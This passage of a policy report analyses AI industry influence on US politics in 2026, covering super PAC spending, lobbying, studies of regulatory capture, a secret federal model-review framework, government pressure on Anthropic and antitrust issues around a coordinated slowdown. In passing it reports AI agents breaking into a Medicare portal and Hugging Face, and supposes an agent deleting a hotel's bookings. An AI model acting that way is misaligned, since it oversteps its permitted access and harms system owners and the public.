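
Other evidence suggests that deterrence was weak, at least by late 2026. Bores kept campaigning on AI, and the candidate who beat him also supported AI safety. Congress did not pass the preemption law that Leading the Future wanted. Andrews evidently thought it was safe to attack a candidate over data centres while the industry was spending millions in her race. This doesn't rule out an effect on less confident politicians, who would be unlikely to admit that a super PAC had scared them.

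Researchers could look for that effect by recording who sponsored AI bills before and after November 2025. If Leading the Future's campaign deterred people, members facing close primaries should have become more cautious than retiring members. Interviews with legislative staff could help rule out other explanations, such as a party leader's decision to drop the subject. The network's remaining $20 million also matters, because politicians planning for 2028 have to consider how it could be spent.

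### What federal lobbying reports reveal

Lobbying is a more direct way to influence a bill than election spending, and it has cost far less. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $24 million.

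These 2024 figures predate the fight over preemption, so they are only a baseline for judging current lobbying. Andreessen's $25 million gift to Leading the Future was about 14 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

Federal lobbying reports are a poor guide to influence. A company must list the bills and subjects it lobbied on and whether it contacted the House, the Senate or an agency, but it does not have to name the officials it met or say what changes it asked for. The spending totals also leave out state lobbying and most public advertising. A lobbyist who spends an afternoon getting one word deleted from a definition may achieve more than a million-dollar campaign, but the report would hardly show it.

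### Three attempts to study capture

In three studies published between 2024 and 2026, researchers looked beyond money, using expert interviews, news coverage and public comments to US agencies. The studies are useful for understanding how companies try to influence policy, but none can show that companies' actions moved a rule away from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss require that evidence before anyone calls it capture.

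#### Interviews with 17 experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 about what captured US AI policy would look like, which companies were influential, and how those companies were using their influence. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

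- agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss (15 of 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as direct lobbying (13);
- academic capture, in which industry money affects what researchers study or conclude (10);
- information management, in which companies choose what to share and what to withhold (9);
- status, when officials defer to people because of their prestige (7);
- media capture (7).

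This is a useful baseline because it predates both super PAC networks. Campaign money was not among the six most common channels, but eighteen months later Leading the Future had about $100 million. It also suggests that elections are only a small part of the subject, since a company that decides which problem Congress focuses on may never need to defeat a candidate.

The sample of seventeen experts is small, and the study counted how many of them mentioned each channel of influence but did not measure what each channel achieved. Fifteen may have mentioned agenda-setting because it is easy to see. To show capture, the researchers would have had to trace particular decisions through drafts, meeting records and interviews with the officials who made them, and assess whether the final policy was worse for the public.

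#### Mechanisms coded from 100 news articles

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that could help companies capture AI policy, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing". They then searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

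Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance on which they could not agree. The method is legitimate, but the low initial agreement shows that deciding whether a news story describes capture takes a lot of judgment.

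The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The totals are therefore an unreliable measure of how common each tactic is, because they reflect what journalists write about and which stories the researchers picked. Newspapers may also never report a company's most effective lobbying.

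Some of the mechanisms are not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the study's most common category was evasion of the law, which includes disregarding copyright or privacy rules. A company that breaks a privacy law may be trying to avoid regulation, but it has not necessarily changed what any regulator does. Lobbying is not necessarily capture either, because it can fail.

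Birhane and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, describing the study as mainly descriptive and saying that it does not try to measure how much capture occurs. They write that their results "do not speak to potential correlations or causal effects" between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. Yet they conclude that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that journalists have reported a wide variety of attempts at influence.

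The list could still be a good starting point for testing capture. Researchers could take 50 proposed AI rules, record which mechanisms companies used on each, and compare the final texts with the first drafts. They would need to include rules that companies ignored and rules they fought and lost. Otherwise they could not tell whether lobbying weakened a rule or whether it became weaker as first drafts usually do.

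#### Evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues came closer to observing the regulatory process itself. Their November 2026 study found that businesses cite fewer sources than universities and civil society groups do. They started with 13,698 comments to ten federal agencies and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with near-identical comments from mass campaigns and some other material, which left 2,664.

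Businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did, although the researchers had expected them to because food companies had done so in an earlier study. Only 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, and these included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. An agency that relied too heavily on a few prolific organisations might get a narrow view of the evidence even if no industry controlled the agency.

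A smaller finding is less favourable to business. When companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research, and many are good, but an agency official may find it hard to judge a company's unreviewed study of its own product. Tran and colleagues present this finding only as a pattern for further research.

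The study's data cleaning removed supplementary attachments, such as reports and articles that commenters added to their submissions. This makes sense in a study of what commenters cite, but it limits what the study can show about Wagner's theory that companies overwhelm regulators with material, because officials have to read the attachments too.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns whether comments influence regulators. Tran and colleagues could not test this because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Even a citation by the agency would be weak evidence of influence. They describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments largely to protect their rules in court.

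| Study | Evidence | What it would need to show capture |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 17 expert interviews | Records that trace particular decisions to industry influence |
| Birhane and colleagues | 249 instances in 100 news articles | Outcomes for comparable rules with and without each mechanism |
| Tran and colleagues | Citations in 2,664 public comments | Final rules to compare with drafts and with what commenters requested |

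Each would also need a defensible account of what the public interest required, which better data about meetings and donations cannot supply.

### Did public attention weaken the industry's influence?

The elections are a reasonable test of Culpepper's claim that business loses power when voters start to pay attention, and the broad pattern fits. Leading the Future spent freely in primaries, which fewer people follow, mostly on ads that avoided the subject of AI. By late October, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, mostly in safe seats, and still held $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

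Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* opinion article by two campaigners who worked against the industry, says Leading the Future pulled back because it feared its support would hurt the candidates it meant to help.

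Leading the Future might have concentrated on primaries even if AI had been popular with voters. Primaries usually draw fewer voters and less money, so each dollar goes further, and in a safe seat the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. But that would not explain why the group's donors stopped giving, or why Altman and Brockman publicly lost interest.

The industry's spending seems to have created some of the attention that hurt it. Industry groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and Bores became much better known after Leading the Future attacked him. A $100 million fund that works partly by frightening politicians can't easily influence them quietly, because they have to hear about its campaigns to fear them.

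Public First complicates the theory because it too depends on business money. Anthropic's side gained from the attention, probably because its demands were closer to what voters wanted, as Mark Smith's research on the US Chamber of Commerce would suggest. Anthropic's support for regulation could still serve its own interests, for instance if strict rules cost its competitors more. A critic would have to examine the rules to find out.

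Voters also focused on data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day, largely over electricity bills, water and pollution. None of those measures decided who pays when an AI agent deletes a hotel's bookings, or what a prosecutor must prove after a break-in. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) identified preemption as the industry's central demand. A member of Congress could oppose every data centre in the district and still accept a developer's wording on preemption.

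## Direct dealings between frontier developers and the US government

Super PACs must publish what they spend on each federal candidate, but frontier developers and federal officials disclose much less about their direct dealings with each other. In 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing new models under rules it has not published. It also acted against Anthropic twice, and a judge called one of those actions illegal retaliation. The leading developers asked for permission to slow down together.

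### A model review under unpublished rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a classified method for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for reviewing those models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for the framework's text. According to its *Complaint* (2026), a developer would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a new model, and selected "trusted partners" would also get access before the general release.

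The administration finished the framework around August 1 but did not publish it. An official told reporters that just because documents were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' reporting, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises. The framework covers closed models that could endanger national security, but not models whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and even the developer's employees face restrictions on using it. The White House briefed invited companies on August 4. It has not said which partners get early access, or whether any of them is a foreign government.

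The restriction on employees could be valuable, since the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. But the review takes place shortly before release, so a developer could presumably use a model internally for months before any official saw it.

The administration's legal basis for holding back a model is uncertain. Trump's order cannot by itself bind private companies, and the administration has named no statute that gives it this power. It does not need one if developers are free to refuse, but they had reason to doubt that they were. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau relied on export-control powers that, according to Protect Democracy, nobody had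 used before to control access to an AI model. Officials first allowed only trusted partners back onto Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

In late June, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the US government had vetted. The government had requested this but issued no public order. OpenAI may have considered the limit sensible, but refusing would also have been hard, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

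No court seems to have decided whether export-control law allows a directive like the one Anthropic received. Legion LegalTech sued the government over the directive on June 23, but the bureau lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a judge with little to decide.

### Sixty withheld pages

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued them on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government withheld every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

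| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity statute, and privilege |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, that discusses legal authority | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may use a model early | 46 | National security, the same statute, and business confidentiality |

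The government's strongest argument is for withholding the partner list, because a foreign intelligence service would want to know which companies hold an unreleased model that is good at hacking. Its argument for withholding the framework is weaker. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified records, and an official indicated in August that the framework was unclassified. The privilege for internal deliberations protects advice and drafts, but officials now apply the framework to companies, and some of those companies have seen it. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, so a judge could still rule in its favor.

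The index suggests that the legal basis is thin, because the only record the government cited on the subject is a draft written nine days before Trump signed the order. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. The judge can privately read the sixty pages of records in an afternoon.

Protect Democracy argues that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify". Victims have the same difficulty. Suppose the agent that deleted the hotel's bookings ran on a model that had passed the federal review. The hotel's lawyers could not find out whether officials had tested the model for break-ins or had allowed its release despite seeing a warning, but the developer could tell a jury that the government had reviewed it.

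Outsiders also cannot judge whether the testers are competent. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies that jointly set up the classified tests, is "in tatters" after losing a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its results, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The center had published more than 40 evaluations by then.

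OpenAI was more open about its own failure. About six weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it published a 37-page technical report. Two outside groups it had invited to investigate published their own analysis the same day.

Trump's order also led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and government agencies coordinate to find and fix software flaws. Companies that share information through it appear to rely on liability protections in the 2015 statute, which Congress has recently renewed only for short periods. An official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections. The White House has not named the participating companies or published their terms, so members of Congress may not know which companies they are voting to protect. By September the administration had narrowed the programme, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White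 House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Some developers say they want stricter federal control than a voluntary review. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in June for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

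Any developer may slow down by itself, and in November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But the Sherman Act bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four developers that each release a better model every two months agreed to do so every four months, their subscribers would keep paying $20 a month for a product that improves half as fast. To an antitrust lawyer, this looks like a cartel restricting output, which courts usually condemn without weighing its benefits.

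Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

A lawsuit of this kind, filed in September, already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of coordinating to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and it is not clear that publicly praising a competitor's essay counts as one.

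### The request for an antitrust exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point earlier in the year secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

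An antitrust exemption could help leading AI developers keep competitors out. If four of them could legally agree on how fast to improve their models, they would have less to fear from each other and could choose terms that favored them over a fifth company. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for exemptions a ruse.

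They may be right, but the request also has an innocent explanation. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to competitors, so even one that sincerely fears an accident may not slow down unless its competitors agree to do the same. Its lawyers would tell it not to seek that agreement without an exemption.

Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

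Antitrust guidance would help developers that want to share test results or agree on how to contain their agents, but it would be much less useful for a slowdown in AI development. The Justice Department can tell a company in a business review letter that it does not intend to sue, but the letter does not stop a subscriber from suing.

Developers could avoid the problem by asking Congress to impose the slowdown. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers, so competitors can lobby jointly for a statute. The limits would then be public and would apply equally to companies that took no part in the talks.

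### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's charge of capture

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators with much the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. Amodei does not want a general pause, but a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) describes this as a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

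David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Sacks told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026).

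Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, though that alone does not prove regulatory capture. Karpf points out that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and a leading company may benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking. Anthropic has also given money to Public First's nonprofit arm.

It is more useful to look at what a rule would do. A safety rule should make a particular accident less likely, and its supporters should be able to explain how. A newcomer with a good model, little money and no friends in Washington should also be able to comply, at a cost that reflects how dangerous its model is. If the newcomer would need the leaders' consent or a budget like theirs, the rule is a barrier, whatever else it achieves. Applied to Amodei's proposals, the test gives these results:

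| Proposal | What it could prevent | What could make it a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A release whose dangers nobody had examined | The same paperwork for a ten-person start-up |
| Outside testing | A developer hiding or overlooking a failed test | Too few approved testers, all booked by the leaders |
| Evaluators inside the company | Concealed accidents with internal models | Evaluators who also work for competitors |
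| Power to block training | A model its developer could not control | Unpublished criteria, or officials with favourites |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | Models improving faster than people can check them | A wait that also binds developers far behind |

The effect of the waiting period would depend on which models it covered. If it applied only to a model stronger than any other in use, the leader would have to wait while its competitors caught up by as much as 90 days. If it applied to each developer's own next model, everyone would wait and the leader would keep its lead. Anthropic would lose more under the narrow rule, but the broad rule would be safer if competitors' models were also dangerous.

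Most of Amodei's proposals pass the test as long as they apply only to frontier developers, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies. The antitrust exemption does worse because the leading developers would write the terms themselves. The federal review is also flawed, because a newcomer cannot prepare for requirements it has not seen.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime as a way to discipline AI developers, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This position is coherent, but it depends on victims being able to win their lawsuits, which is still uncertain in the chatbot cases, and on developers being able to pay damages.

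### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Federal officials can also put pressure on developers. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, use Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company labelled a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on military systems.

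Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) called the label "potentially crippling". A defence contractor that used Claude to write code might have dropped it as a precaution, even if it worked perfectly.

Anthropic sued. Twenty-seven days after Trump's directive, on March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against both measures. She reasoned that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. She said the measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". A senior Pentagon official called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

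As Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) observed, the department had weakened its own case by continuing to use Claude, since it would have cut off a real saboteur's access.

By September 8, a court had struck down the blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Faegre Drinker. After the March ruling in Anthropic's favour, the legal directory Chambers had warned that higher courts might overturn the ruling's free speech analysis or limit it to the unusual facts of the case.

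Even a final victory would give Anthropic limited protection. Under Lin's reasoning, the government could still stop buying Claude, and a developer that depended on federal contracts might drop its conditions to keep them. Anthropic could also afford good lawyers, and it was easier to prove retaliation because Trump's directive was public. A start-up that got the same message in a phone call would have had much less evidence.

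The June export-control directive came less than three months after Lin's injunction. It may have had a sound security reason, and nobody has shown that it was a second punishment, but the government has published too little about it for outsiders to rule that out.

### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages.

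OpenAI and Anthropic answered on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to their findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The National Security Agency's request has no obvious legal force. The agency gathers intelligence and protects government systems, and it has no general power to order a private company to stop doing mathematics. Other parts of the government have narrower powers. The patent office can impose secrecy on an invention, and export controls can restrict some technical information. When academic cryptography worried the agency in the early 1980s, researchers agreed to voluntarily submit papers for review.

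A request can still be unlawful if it carries a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers "advice" about objectionable books, because the booksellers reasonably took it as an order. Anthropic might read a security agency's request the same way, since it had ninety minutes to respond to the last federal directive. But a court can consider whether a request carried a threat only if a company sues, and a company that wants good relations with the government may prefer to comply quietly.

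The pause might be wise even if nobody could enforce it, since publishing a serious weakness before anyone can repair it would help criminals. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagrees with slowing the research. She argues for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but warns that discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies.

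The public learned of the request from a newspaper. If the companies had agreed to it, two private firms and an intelligence agency might have decided how long everyone else would rely on weak encryption.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Four of the five are also defendants in the antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown.

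The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a court can find a practice unfair even if no other statute forbids it. Under one test, California courts weigh a practice's harm to the public against its usefulness. The nonprofits can therefore argue that no product is useful enough to justify a risk of catastrophe.

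Their main evidence is that the companies' own leaders have said the technology could threaten humanity. Amodei, for example, wrote in June that the most powerful systems might soon look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" than airplanes or cars (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*). A defendant would struggle to dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. But if the argument succeeds, lawyers will advise other executives not to voice such fears.

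The nonprofits face several legal obstacles:

- **Standing.** A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. An organisation can qualify by showing that it diverted staff and money to counter it, but not if it did so just to sue.
- **Proof.** A judge has to compare benefits that people already get from AI with a disaster that has not happened and whose probability experts dispute.
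- **The remedy.** An order would need to define a "frontier" model, and someone would have to check whether five companies were obeying it. California judges can decline cases that would require them to run complex economic policy.
- **Free speech and federal power.** The companies could argue that the First Amendment protects their research, and that one state's court should not decide how fast the whole country develops AI.

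A court is unlikely to halt frontier development under this law. The nonprofits might do better with a narrower request, such as an order against running agents on the open internet without monitoring. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins would be strong evidence for such an order. Discovery could also make internal safety documents public, although the defendants will first try to have the case dismissed. In early December, about three weeks after the suit was filed, no ruling had been reported.

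### Open pressure and hidden bargains

In these dealings, company power over the state looks less threatening than one would expect from the feedback argument. The world's richest AI developers openly asked for an antitrust exemption, and officials mocked the request. Sacks has responded similarly to Amodei's proposals, and any bill based on them would go through public hearings where competitors could object.

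The state's power over companies is more dangerous than companies' influence over the state, because an agency can cut off a developer's products worldwide before a court can intervene. Courts can restrain this power when officials use it openly. Anthropic won an injunction in under a month, while The New York Times has waited almost three years for a ruling on fair use.

Hidden bargains are more dangerous than open disputes because they can conceal both favouritism and coercion. Competitors cannot challenge OpenAI's June agreement if it was a favour, and the public cannot tell whether officials forced OpenAI to sign. At least one side in an open dispute has a reason to go to court, whereas both parties to a hidden bargain may prefer silence. The developer keeps its early customers, and the officials avoid having to cite a statute.

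Some secrecy is necessary, because a published list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. But the government could keep the test results and partners' names secret while publishing the seven-page framework, its legal basis and the criteria for choosing partners. It could also put every request to a developer in writing, including those it describes as voluntary, and send a copy to the relevant committees of Congress.
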